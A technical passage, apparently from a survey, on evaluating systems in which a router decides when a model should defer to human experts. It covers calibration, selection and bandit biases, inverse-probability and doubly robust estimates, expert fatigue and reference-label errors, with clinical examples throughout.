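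Calibrating the predictions for each expert separately doesn't always solve this. Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard, and both experts are right on 90% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. For each expert, a separate network classifies cases as easy or hard, and is right three times out of four. Each network is perfectly calibrated over all cases if it predicts 85% for cases it classifies as easy and 75% for the rest. The router queries the expert with the higher prediction, so when the networks disagree, it uses the "easy" classification and ignores the other. At least one network classifies the case as easy 69% of the time, so the average prediction for the chosen expert is 81.9%, but the chosen expert is right only 80% of the time.

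Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, after a 2006 article by Smith and Winkler. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size when someone measures several candidates and picks the one with the best result. If the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate is the standard deviation of the errors times a factor that grows with the number of candidates, from about 0.56 for two to about 1.54 for ten. With a standard deviation of five percentage points, a router would overestimate its chosen expert's chance of being right by an average of about three points with two experts and eight with ten.

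The effect can occur even with a single expert, because the router also chooses between the expert and the model. Suppose the expert is five points less accurate than the model on every case, and the router's estimate of the difference has a standard error of five points. The router defers when error in the estimate puts the expert ahead, which happens in about one case in six. On those cases, the router overestimates the expert's advantage by an average of 7.6 points, according to the paper's calculation for a single candidate.

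Queried accuracy doesn't have this bias because it counts the chosen expert's right answers and doesn't use the estimates. To correct the estimates, a developer can compare the estimate for the *chosen* expert with that expert's results on fresh data, instead of checking each expert over all cases.

### Small errors near the boundary

ECE weights a gap by the number of cases, regardless of whether the gap changes any decisions. In the three-bin example, the largest gap is in the lowest bin, where the router underestimates the expert's accuracy by 12 points. This gap is harmless if the model is right 80% of the time, because the expert's true accuracy there is only 62% and the model should answer anyway.

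The three-point gap in the middle bin could be more serious. Suppose 100 of the bin's 300 cases come from a hospital where the expert is right 89% of the time, and the expert is right 65% of the time on the other 200. The average is still 73%. The router predicts 70% for all of them and keeps them all, so the system loses nine correct answers on the first hospital's cases. Raising the prediction from 70% to 73% would remove the gap without changing any decisions.

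Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026). Suppose queries are free and a router's predictions are correct on average within certain groups of cases. Then the router makes the best possible decisions if and only if no group mixes cases where the expert is better with cases where the model is better.

Splitting the cases into finer groups helps only if the router has the information that distinguishes them. It doesn't when the difference lies in a patient's history that only the expert has. The more an expert's skill varies between similar cases, the finer the groups the router needs. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, the router would contain so much information about the expert's judgement that the expert might be unnecessary.

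Accurate predictions for individual inputs are hard to learn, because each input usually provides only one right or wrong answer. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of estimating a model's expected loss on each CIFAR-10 image. Calculating it from a strong network's class probabilities gave a squared error of 0.97, compared with 4.07 for the best network trained to predict the loss directly. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident probabilities, raised the first method's error to 5.13, so a correction designed for averages can make individual estimates worse. A router can't use the first method for a human expert, because the calculation requires the expert's answer, which the router doesn't have before the query.

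The evaluator can bring the binned test from the previous section closer to the deferral decision by binning the deferred cases by the expert's *predicted advantage* over the model and comparing it with the observed gain in each bin. Unlike the expert's ECE, this comparison includes errors in the model's confidence. If the router overestimates the expert's chance of being right by three points and underestimates the model's by three, the predicted advantage is six points too high, although neither error looks large by itself.

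### Using calibration and queried accuracy together

Queried accuracy measures the outcomes of the router's decisions, and the calibration test uses the same right and wrong answers to check the predictions behind those decisions. On queried cases, the average of the observed accuracies in the reliability diagram, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is exactly the queried accuracy. Subtracting queried accuracy from the mean prediction for the chosen experts gives the router's net overestimate, and ECE can't be smaller than its absolute value.

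Suppose the clinic's router predicted an average chance of 96% that the radiologists would be right on its 300 deferred scans. They were right on 90%, so the router overestimated them by six points. If the model would have been right on 80% and the router estimated that correctly, the predicted gain from deferring was 16 points and the actual gain was 10. At a query cost of 0.12, or 12 points, deferring these scans would have seemed justified by the router's estimates, but the actual gain was smaller than the query cost. The queried accuracy of 90% doesn't show this shortfall.

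Queried accuracy can in turn reveal a failure that the calibration test misses. Suppose half the cases are chest scans and half are bone scans. One expert is right on 90% of chest scans and 30% of bone scans, and the other has the reverse accuracies, so each is right on 60% of all cases. A router that predicts 60% for both experts on every case is perfectly calibrated, but it can only choose between them at random, so its queried accuracy is 60%. A router that sent each scan to the expert who is better at that type would reach 90%.

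## Estimating accuracy when only the queried expert's answer is seen

A benchmark often includes every expert's answer to every input, so a researcher can work out what would have happened under any routing. A deployed system has only the answers of the experts it queried. If the clinic's model reads 700 of 1,000 mammograms itself and sends the other 300 to radiologists, nobody learns how the radiologists would have read the 700, or how reader B would have read a mammogram that went to reader A.

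The evaluator therefore can't tell from the log which kept cases were *missed deferrals*, where asking an expert would have been worthwhile, or which queries went to the wrong expert. If the true diagnosis is eventually known for every patient, the evaluator can at least put an upper limit on how many errors experts could have corrected. The clinic's model got 35 of its 700 kept scans wrong, so that limit is 35. But the radiologists might have corrected none of them, or misread some scans that the model got right.

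### Selective labels

Judges have the same difficulty with bail, because they never find out whether a defendant they refused bail would have returned for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. Existing decisions determine which outcomes are observed, so the observed cases aren't a random sample.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while helping a company automate small loans. When the software and a loan officer disagreed, the repayment record showed who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused loans were never made and so had no repayment record.

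The same is true of deferral. The clinic's log is enough to evaluate a stricter router, which would defer only some of the 300 scans the radiologists have already read. A router that would defer other scans is harder to evaluate. Suppose a new router would defer 250 of the same scans and 50 that the model now keeps. The radiologists could be right on anywhere from none to all of those 50, so the new system's overall accuracy is uncertain by five percentage points. If the clinic assumes they would get between 80% and 98% right, the range shrinks to 0.9 points, but it then depends on that assumption.

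Lakkaraju and colleagues narrow the gap by using differences between judges. Their method, *contraction*, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. The algorithm removes those it ranks as riskiest until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return with how many of the stricter judge's released defendants did. This works if the judges see similar defendants. Likewise, if two hospitals have similar patients and one defers 40% of scans, its log can be used to test a router that would defer 30%, but not one that would defer 50%.

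Deferral is easier to study than bail in one respect. A judge may react to a defendant's manner in court, which nobody records, whereas a router is software whose inputs are logged. Two scans with the same inputs have the same chance of going to a radiologist, regardless of how well the radiologist would have read them. Statisticians call the unseen answers *missing at random*. This stops being true if staff can override the router, for example by pulling out a scan because the patient looks ill.

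### Weighting by the chance of a query

Suppose an expert is right on 90% of one half of the inputs and 50% of the other. The router queries the expert with probability 0.9 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. With 1,000 inputs, the expected counts are:

| | First half | Second half | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Expert's true accuracy | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Queries | 450 | 50 | 500 |
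| Right answers | 405 | 25 | 430 |
| Weight per answer | 1.11 | 10 | |
| Weighted right answers | 450 | 250 | 700 |

Queried accuracy is 86% (430 out of 500), but the expert is right on only 70% of all inputs. The gap is a sign of good routing, but 86% would be a poor estimate of the expert's accuracy if the clinic started to defer every input.

To recover the 70%, the evaluator gives each answer a weight of one divided by the probability of the query. A query in the second half had a one-in-ten chance, so its answer stands for ten inputs. The estimate is

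(1/n) × Σ G_i T_i / p_i,

where n is the number of inputs, p_i is the probability that the router would query the expert on input i, G_i is 1 if it did, and T_i is 1 if the expert was right. This is *inverse-probability weighting*. It is correct on average because G_i/p_i has an average of exactly 1 for every input. With several experts, p_i is the probability of querying the particular expert under study.

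The method works only if every input had some chance of a query. If the router never queried the expert in the second half, no weight could make up for the missing answers. The formula would give 45%, and dividing by the total weight instead of n would give 90%. Most routers with a cutoff have this problem because they query with probability 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. The developer has to add some random queries before the evaluator can use the weights.

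### How many random queries, and at what cost

The clinic could ask its radiologists to read a random 5% of the scans that the model keeps. That adds 35 readings per 1,000 scans, which count as 1.75 errors at a query cost of 0.05. If exactly one of the radiologists and the model is right on a tenth of those scans, the standard error of the radiologists' advantage in accuracy is about five percentage points after one batch and 1.5 after twelve. The clinic can use the same number of readings more efficiently by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff and weighting the answers accordingly.

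Rare queries make the estimate unstable because a few answers get large weights. In the example with two halves, the standard error of the weighted estimate is five points, compared with two points for 500 queries spread evenly. If the router queried the second half with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, about five answers would come from that half. Each correct answer would raise the estimate by ten points, and the standard error would be 16 points.

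A prediction of the expert's accuracy can reduce this variation. The *doubly robust* estimate starts with a predicted accuracy m_i for every input, whether or not the router queried the expert on it, and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors:

(1/n) × Σ [m_i + (G_i / p_i)(T_i − m_i)].

Correct predictions of 90% and 50% for the two halves reduce the standard error from 5.0 to 3.7 points. Even if the predictions are wrong, the estimate is correct on average as long as the query probabilities are right and the evaluator fits the predictions on separate data.

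Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, tested these estimates on a related problem. An abstaining classifier declines to answer some inputs, and the evaluator wants to know how well it would have done if it had to answer them all. The missing answers are the classifier's own instead of an expert's, but the mathematics is the same. In their simulation, two classifiers each abstained with probability 0.8 near their decision boundaries and 0.2 elsewhere. The evaluator had 2,000 inputs and had to estimate these probabilities.

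The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true difference between the classifiers over 1,000 simulated datasets. An accurate method should miss about 5% of the time.

| Method | Missed the truth | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores only | 91% | 0.01 |
| Inverse-probability weights | 3% | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 0.06 |

These results come from a flexible combination of several learning methods. With simple linear models, the doubly robust interval never contained the true value, because both the predicted scores and the estimated probabilities were wrong. An evaluator of a deferral system can avoid errors in the probabilities by logging the true query probability at each decision.

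Choe and colleagues also varied the minimum chance of an answer. The doubly robust intervals were reliable down to a minimum of about 0.2, but below that they missed the true value too often. The limit depends on the problem, and known probabilities should help, but a 1% random sample may still not be enough.

### Is random deferral practical?

Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity when answers are missing because they consider random abstention impractical in deferring systems. A hospital, for example, could hardly choose at random to let software handle a worrying scan alone.

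This is a good argument against randomly *withholding* cases from an expert. But an evaluator rarely needs to do that, because the model can usually answer a deferred case in the background. In this section, the missing answers are the experts', and the clinic has to add readings to get them. The extra readings take up the radiologists' time but don't remove anyone's protection. To find out whether reader B would do better than reader A on certain scans, the clinic can have both read a random sample of them, which is safer than randomly sending some of reader A's scans to reader B alone.

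The objection is stronger for an outside auditor who can't run the model. For such cases, Choe and colleagues propose that a regulator could require vendors to reveal the hidden answer on an agreed share of the inputs where their system abstains. They worry that companies may use abstention to limit their liability, and cite a US investigation into 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver just before a crash. An auditor could use the revealed answers to estimate the average gain over all deferred cases, whereas regression discontinuity estimates the gain only at the cutoff.

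### When past answers decide the next query

A router that keeps learning introduces another bias, even if all cases are equally difficult. Suppose an expert is right half the time. The router queries the expert once, and again only if the first answer was right.

- Half of all runs end after one wrong answer, with an accuracy of 0%.
- A quarter have a right answer and then a wrong one, for 50%.
- A quarter have two right answers, for 100%.

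The average of these accuracies is 37.5%, although the expert's true accuracy is 50%. Pooling the counts gives the correct figure, since four typical runs contain six queries and three right answers. But pooling only helps an evaluator who has many runs, such as the logs of many clinics that each started afresh, and a single deployment provides only one run.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens in general. They studied *bandit* algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options and see only the chosen option's result. If an algorithm favours options that have done well so far, the average result it records for every option is, in expectation, at or below the true average. (With more than two options, they also assume that an option's results don't affect the choice among the others.) This happens because an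 option that starts luckily gets more trials, which pull its average back down towards the true one, while an option that starts unluckily gets fewer, so its low average tends to persist.

They give an exact formula for a small case. An algorithm tries two options once each and then gives the third trial to the one that did better, or to option 1 if they tie. If the options succeed with probabilities a and b, the biases are

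option 1: −½ a(1 − a)b

option 2: −½ b(1 − b)(1 − a).

When two experts are right 80% and 70% of the time, their recorded accuracies average 74.4% and 67.9%. The better expert's recorded accuracy falls further below the true value, so the apparent gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6.5.

The bias usually fades for an expert whom the router queries often, and is mainly a concern for one dropped after a few bad answers. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with 500 rounds, the bias for the best option soon approached zero under an algorithm that deliberately revisits little-tried options, but levelled off below zero under a greedy algorithm, which always picks the current leader. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the recorded average converges to the true value.

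This bias can work against the selection effect from the table with two halves. Good routing raises an expert's accuracy on queried inputs above their accuracy on all inputs, while adaptive querying lowers the recorded figure. If the developer freezes the router for the test period, the bias from adaptive querying goes away, because the experts' answers no longer affect the router's choices.

For a router that must keep learning, the evaluator has several options:

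- **Hold back some answers.** Nie and colleagues compare their own statistical correction with the simple use of held-out data. An answer that the router never learns from can't affect how often it queries the expert afterwards.
- **Use the weights.** They still give the right average if each one is based on the query probability at the time. In the example above, the probability of a second query after a wrong answer is zero, so weighting can't help. If it were 0.2, each answer from such a query would get a weight of 5, and the bias would disappear.
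- **Correct the intervals too.** *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) points out that adaptive sampling distorts ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests as well as averages.

*The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists several such corrections, including a bias correction for linear models by Deshpande and colleagues (2018), weights that adjust for changing query probabilities by Hadad and colleagues (2021), and doubly robust methods for decisions that depend on an input by Bibaut and colleagues (2021). The doubly robust methods are closest to deferral, where the router's choice depends on the case.

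Most of these methods estimate the average result of each option. An evaluator may instead want to know how a different router would have performed on the logged cases. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) notes that the existing weighting methods for this question apply only when the new router's policy is fixed. They can't test a router that would have kept learning from its own queries.

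### Sampling error

Even without bias, if an expert gets 45 of 50 queries right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 79% to 96%. With 450 of 500 right, the interval is 87% to 92%.

These figures use the Wilson interval. For an observed accuracy q on n queries, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The simpler formula of two standard errors either side of the observed accuracy works well for large samples but poorly near 100%. For 49 right answers out of 50, it gives an upper limit of 102%. If an evaluator compares ten experts on 50 queries each, some will probably look several percentage points better or worse than they are.

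### Comparing systems that defer at different rates

Suppose two clinics with similar patients report the following results.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 10% | 40% |
| Queried accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Retained accuracy | 93% | 96% |
| Overall accuracy | 91.7% | 93.6% |

System 2 is ahead on all three accuracies, but it uses 30 more queries per hundred scans to gain 1.9 points of overall accuracy. Its total cost is therefore lower only if a query costs less than about 0.063 times the cost of an error. Its higher accuracy on queried scans doesn't show that its experts or its router are better, because system 1 may send its experts only the hardest tenth of scans, while system 2 also sends many easier ones.

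If an evaluator can run both systems on a test set with complete answers, the fairest comparison is overall accuracy minus the cost of queries, or overall accuracy at the same deferral rate. If both systems are live, the clinic can randomly assign each incoming scan to one of them. It then only needs to know whether each final answer was correct and how many queries each system made. D'Amour explains a similar result by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) for bail and loans, where a randomised trial can measure the difference in decision quality between two live systems even though many outcomes are missing under both. For a system that hasn't gone live, the data give only upper and lower limits, which become tighter when both arms of the trial are combined.

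Different deferral rates also distort comparisons of the underlying models. In a simulation by Choe and colleagues, one classifier answered 55% of inputs and the other 62%. On the inputs each answered, the first was ahead by 4.4 percentage points. It would have been ahead by 11.6 points if both had answered everything, because the second abstained on many inputs it would have gotten wrong. The doubly robust interval, 7.7 to 14.5 points, contained the true difference.

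They also compared two copies of one CIFAR-100 classifier with different confidence cutoffs. The stricter copy scored higher on the images it answered, but the method correctly found no difference between the underlying classifiers. Neither copy abstained at random, however, so the method was not guaranteed to be right. They explain that it succeeded because the copies abstained on similar images and happened to have similar scores on them.

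### Looking at a live figure repeatedly

Many teams monitor queried accuracy over time and act when it crosses a threshold. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a sample size fixed in advance and a single check. If a team checks at five evenly spaced points and acts the first time the interval excludes the target, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%, and with ten checks it is about 19%.

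Stopping when the result looks good also inflates the result. If a manager tests the expert who is right half the time, stopping after a right first answer but otherwise asking for one more, half of the tests end at 100%, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 0%. The average is 62.5%. Shin and colleagues (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that such "optimistic" stopping pushes averages up, as does choosing which option to report because it did well. Accuracy estimates from a live router may have both this upward bias and the downward bias from adaptive querying, so the direction of the total error isn't obvious.

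A team can avoid the problem by setting the date of the analysis in advance. If it wants to check the results at any time, it can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Choe and colleagues adapt one to their doubly robust estimate. Its intervals are about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary interval at the sample size for which the evaluator tunes the sequence. For the clinic's 300 deferred scans, the margin would grow from about 3.4 points to a little over five.

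### When experts and their availability change

All of these intervals describe a fixed accuracy, but experts get tired, gain experience and change shifts. Dang and colleagues designed their online method for such changes. In each round, the algorithm sees an input and a list of available experts, then either gives its own answer or queries one of them. It learns only whether that choice was right. If its own answer is wrong, it doesn't find out the correct one. This is called *bandit feedback*, and it is more limited than the feedback in the clinic, where the true diagnosis may arrive later.

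When the algorithm explores at random, it picks from all available actions, including the one it currently ranks best. It weights the result of each choice by one over the probability of making that choice. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the algorithm's average extra loss relative to the best single rule in hindsight shrinks to zero. This is a modest standard when experts change, because even the best single rule may do badly over the whole period.

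Their main experiment uses 100,000 news articles from the Reuters4 dataset, which has four categories. Each of three simulated experts knows two categories and guesses on the others. In the hardest version, their knowledge gradually changes over the run:

| Expert | Categories known at the start | Categories known at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

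Each expert also starts with a 70% chance of being available. This chance drifts at random and can end up almost anywhere between 0 and 100% over 100,000 rounds. Dang and colleagues report high queried accuracy throughout, a stable average loss and rising overall accuracy. The router sent the experts different shares of the articles, and these shares changed over time. The results suggest that the method can follow gradual changes in skill, at least when the experts' strengths match the categories this neatly.

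The experiment also shows why a single accuracy figure for the whole run would be misleading. Expert 1's accuracy on category 1 falls from 100% to 25%, the level of random guessing. If it fell steadily and a router kept sending those articles to expert 1, queried accuracy over the whole run would be about 62%, far above the final 25%. Expert 1's accuracy on *all* articles would not reveal this decline either. If the categories were equally common, it would stay close to 62.5% throughout, because expert 1 improves on two categories while getting worse on the other two.

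An expert's queried accuracy can change with the availability of other experts, even when no expert's ability changes. If expert 1 is away, expert 2 may receive articles that expert 1 would have handled better, and expert 2's queried accuracy then drops.

Random queries would reveal these changes, but the algorithm makes fewer random queries as time passes. It chooses at random half the time in the first 400 rounds, and only 3% of the time by the last round. If all three experts are available, there are seven possible actions, so each expert gets only about 46 random queries in the last 10,000 rounds. For an expert who is right about 60% of the time, an accuracy estimate from that many queries has a standard error of seven percentage points. A falling rate makes sense for an algorithm that has less and less to learn, but an evaluator who wants to detect drift needs a minimum rate of random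 queries.

The simplest precaution is to report queried accuracy for recent windows instead of the whole history. The length of the window is a compromise. Suppose an expert's accuracy is around 90% and falls by one percentage point every 100 queries.

| Queries in the window | Standard error | How far the average lags behind |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 0.25 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1 point |
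| 500 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

A window of about 200 queries would be a reasonable choice here. The developer should set the length in advance, since it is easy to find a window that makes a system look good. The developer should also report each figure with the number of queries, confidence interval, deferral rate and experts' availability. If the clinic also reads a random sample of kept scans, the results for the same window help distinguish a change in the experts from a change in routing.

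### When answers arrive late

Windows are harder to use when experts have a backlog. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, feedback on the language model's answers covers only deferred questions and arrives late because those questions wait in a queue for an expert. The paper assumes that experts are always right, so queried accuracy is 100%. Without occasional reviews of the questions the model keeps, an evaluator could not calculate its accuracy on them (retained accuracy) or overall accuracy.

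A system that learns from such feedback can stop receiving it before its estimates are accurate. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions at a certain confidence level, and the system should keep questions only where the model is right at least 80% of the time. If the first two reviewed answers happen to be right, which has a 36% chance, the estimated accuracy is 100%. The system then keeps all such questions and receives no more feedback about them, so its estimate of the model stays too high. In the bandit examples, the queries ended because of bad luck instead, which left estimates of the experts too low.

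The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a cautious lower limit for the model's accuracy instead of the average so far. With 50,000 rounds and a fixed requirement of 80%, it would need to see 60 right answers in a row before it kept a question at that level. It therefore defers more early on than it would if it knew the true accuracies. The paper proves that the total extra cost grows much more slowly than the number of rounds.

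The backlog also changes which questions the system should defer, because each query makes later questions wait in addition to its direct cost. Suppose the direct cost is 0.05, each waiting question costs 0.001 per round, and the experts finish one question every two rounds on average. Joining a queue of 24 then adds another 0.05. This doubles the effective query cost, so the system should keep some questions that it would defer if the queue were short. It still defers the questions on which the model is weakest. If the experts can make mistakes, this could lower queried accuracy during busy periods even when their skill hasn't changed.

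Late answers can also inflate the accuracy estimate for the most recent period. If radiologists finish easy scans first, this week's figure will leave out the difficult scans still in the queue. An evaluator should assign each case to the date the system deferred it, report how many cases from each period are still open, and wait until few remain before comparing periods.

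## How expert behaviour and reference labels can distort the result

Queried accuracy can mislead even when the log contains every expert's answer to every case. The calculation assumes that the router's choices don't affect how well experts work, that the reference answers are correct, and that the value of an expert's answer depends only on its accuracy.

### Telling people that the model deferred

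Many benchmarks use answers from experts who labelled the data without a model involved. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people do equally well when they know a model has deferred to them.

The task was to decide whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. The model deferred about 1% of images. The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred images, chosen so that the model was right on half. Each image came with the model's prediction, a note that the model had deferred, both, or neither.

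Participants were right on 61.9% of images when they saw only the note about deferral, and on 58.4% when they saw neither the note nor the model's prediction. The averages in the paper imply about 59% with both messages and 56% with the prediction alone. Since the model was right on 50%, deferring gained an average of 11.9 points with the note alone and 8.4 points with neither message. At a query cost of 0.10, deferring would be worthwhile in the first case but not the second. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, but doubt that the result holds for every task.

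Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such effect. They asked 196 people to each sort 20 distorted photographs into 16 classes. One group knew that a model had deferred the images they received, a second received images from the same pool without knowing this, and a third received random test images.

The first two groups were right on 84.51% and 83.73% of images, and the third on 67.13%. The large gap therefore comes from the router's choice of images rather than from telling people about that choice. The model would have been right on only 60% of the deferred images, so the router had found images on which people were much more accurate than the model.

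The small difference between the first two groups doesn't rule out an effect like the one in the Serengeti study. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +5 points. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement over the third group to greater confidence, but participants rated their confidence after the task, and easier images would have raised both confidence and accuracy.

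### A one-sided stream of cases

A router can also affect experts through the mix of cases it sends. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (*Too Much of the Same*, 2026) trained three deferral systems on chest X-rays, 3.21% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred a tenth of all scans, they deferred 38% to 48% of the scans with a collapsed lung. If the condition is equally rare in the test set, 12% to 16% of the deferred scans show it.

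To see how such a shift affects people, the researchers asked 226 participants to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, without feedback. All the images came from the same pool, but the share of smooth galaxies differed between groups. In the table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| Smooth galaxies in the set | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all images shown |
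|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |

People did worse on whichever kind of case was more common. If the two kinds are weighted equally, the groups score 72%, 75% and 74%, which fits the paper's finding of no significant overall difference between groups. But queried accuracy gives every case equal weight, so it falls by nine or ten points when most cases are of one kind.

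The participants may have expected an even mix. The group whose images were 90% smooth answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. If they had judged each image as the balanced group did, the figure would have been 67%. After a long run of identical answers, people in the one-sided groups were also more likely to be wrong when they switched. Pesenti and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and note that visual search studies usually find the opposite problem, that people miss rare targets.

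Radiologists know that cancer is rare in ordinary screening, so they may read scans differently when it is more common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test with a far higher share of cancers than ordinary screening. The radiologists caught a larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised more false alarms. Other differences in the set-up, such as the lack of earlier images for comparison, may have contributed. Cancer is also more common among the scans an expert sees when a router sends mostly suspicious ones, so the expert's error rates from ordinary screening may not apply to them.

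Labels on individual cases can also affect experts' effort. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Some of that difference probably arose because the tagged exams were easier.

### Workload

Long sessions can lower accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a mammography workshop where 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

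*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts whose accuracy depends on how many cases the router has already sent them. Accuracy rises briefly while the experts warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. One example expert starts at 90%, peaks near 100% and eventually drops to 70%. In a session of 100 cases, this expert's queried accuracy would be about 97% if the router sent 20 of them, and about 88% if it sent 60. On the sixtieth case, the expert would have a 73% chance of being right.

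A deferral curve that uses recorded answers misses this effect, because those answers stay the same however many cases the router sends. It therefore overstates accuracy at high deferral rates. Fatigue also means that each query can cause errors on later cases. If one more case lowers the expert's accuracy by half a percentage point on each of the next 30, it causes 0.15 extra errors on average, in addition to the time or money spent on the query itself.

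Routers tend to send too many cases to the best expert. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, developed a training method that can limit each expert's share of the cases. They tested it on Chaoyang, a set of colon tissue images, with three pathologists who were right on 91%, 87% and 99% of images. They aimed for the classifier to handle about a quarter of the images itself.

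| | No limit on shares | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the 91% expert | 16.53% | 26.45% |
| Sent to the 87% expert | 12.06% | 23.09% |
| Sent to the 99% expert | 46.27% | 26.40% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.42% | 96.35% |

Equal shares lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point. But this comparison uses recorded answers too, so it assumes that the best pathologist would be just as accurate with almost twice as many images. If the extra load lowered that expert's accuracy by 2.3 points and the other two stayed as accurate as before, the advantage of unequal shares would disappear. On a second dataset, equal shares raised accuracy, because the experts who did best on the training images did not do as well on the test images.

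### Testing for a change in behaviour

An evaluator can check for these effects by also giving experts some cases that the model kept, without marking which are which. The clinic could randomly assign each deferred scan to a reading session with only deferred scans or to one that also includes kept scans. If radiologists read the deferred scans more accurately in the mixed sessions, reading only deferred scans is lowering their accuracy.

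Both kinds of session should contain the same number of scans so that fatigue doesn't differ between them as well. Shuffling the order makes the first and last scans of a session equally difficult on average, so a fall in accuracy from start to finish suggests fatigue. To test the effect of the message alone, the clinic can keep the mix the same and tell radiologists about the deferral in a random half of the sessions.

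For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point change from 90% accuracy, the clinic would need about 1,600 readings in each condition. It would need fewer if radiologists read the same scans in both conditions, with a long gap in between. Bondi and colleagues had almost 4,000 answers for each of their four messages.

### When experts help to set the reference answer

If a platform stores a content moderator's final decision as the correct answer, the moderator's queried accuracy is 100% by construction, and every disagreement counts as an error by the model. The average gain so equals the share of cases on which the two disagree. On a yes-or-no task, a moderator who decided by tossing a coin would appear to improve accuracy by about 50 points.

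The same problem occurs in a milder form when a panel votes on the reference answer and the expert is a member. Suppose three pathologists and a model are each right on 80% of cases in a yes-or-no task, and all their errors are independent. A pathologist counts as wrong only when the other two agree on the opposite answer, which happens 16% of the time, so each pathologist scores 84%. The panel's vote is right 89.6% of the time. The model matches it when both are right or both are wrong, so the model scores 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or 73.8%. Deferral therefore appears to raise accuracy by about ten points, although the pathologists are no more accurate than the model.

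Several deferral benchmarks treat the annotators' majority vote as the truth. Zhang and colleagues do this with the three Chaoyang pathologists. If Nguyen and colleagues did the same, their best pathologist's 99% accuracy partly measures agreement with that person's own vote. Pesenti and colleagues report that the galaxy and hate-speech datasets also use majority votes, with 30 annotations per galaxy image and three per hate-speech text. An expert's own vote makes little difference among 30 but can make a large one among three. If the expert in Palomba and colleagues' hate-speech test was one of the three annotators, the 34.8-point advantage they estimated at the cutoff is probably too high.

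Leaving the expert out of the panel removes this advantage. In the example, the evaluator could use only cases where the other two pathologists agree. Both the expert and the model would then score 76.5%. But this drops the disputed cases, which are often the ones that matter most for deferral. It also doesn't help if the remaining panel members share the expert's habits, for example because they trained at the same hospital.

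### Wrong labels on difficult cases

Reference answers are often least reliable on the cases that a router defers. In the Serengeti data, Bondi and colleagues checked 400 random images and found three (0.75%) that wrongly carried an animal label. The model deferred only about 1% of images, so if all the wrong labels were among those, about three quarters of the deferred set would be mislabelled. The true figure is probably much lower, but a low overall error rate doesn't guarantee a low one on deferred cases.

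Suppose that, of the clinic's 300 deferred scans, the radiologists and the model were both right on 220, only the radiologists on 50, only the model on 20, and neither on 10. Suppose also that 30 of the reference answers are wrong.

| Reference answers | Radiologists' measured accuracy | Model's measured accuracy | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| 30 wrong at random | 82% | 74% | +8 |
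| 30 wrong, repeating the radiologists' mistakes | 100% | 76.7% | +23.3 |
| 30 wrong, repeating the model's mistakes | 80% | 90% | −10 |

Random errors in the reference labels shrink the measured gain from deferral. On a yes-or-no task, if a share ε of the labels is wrong regardless of whether the system or the expert was right, the measured gain is (1 − 2ε) times the true gain. With ε at 10%, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8, which would change the decision at a query cost of 0.09. Label errors that match the mistakes of either the system or the expert distort the result more, because those mistakes are scored as correct. In the table, the same number of wrong labels can make deferral look harmful or more than twice as useful as it is.

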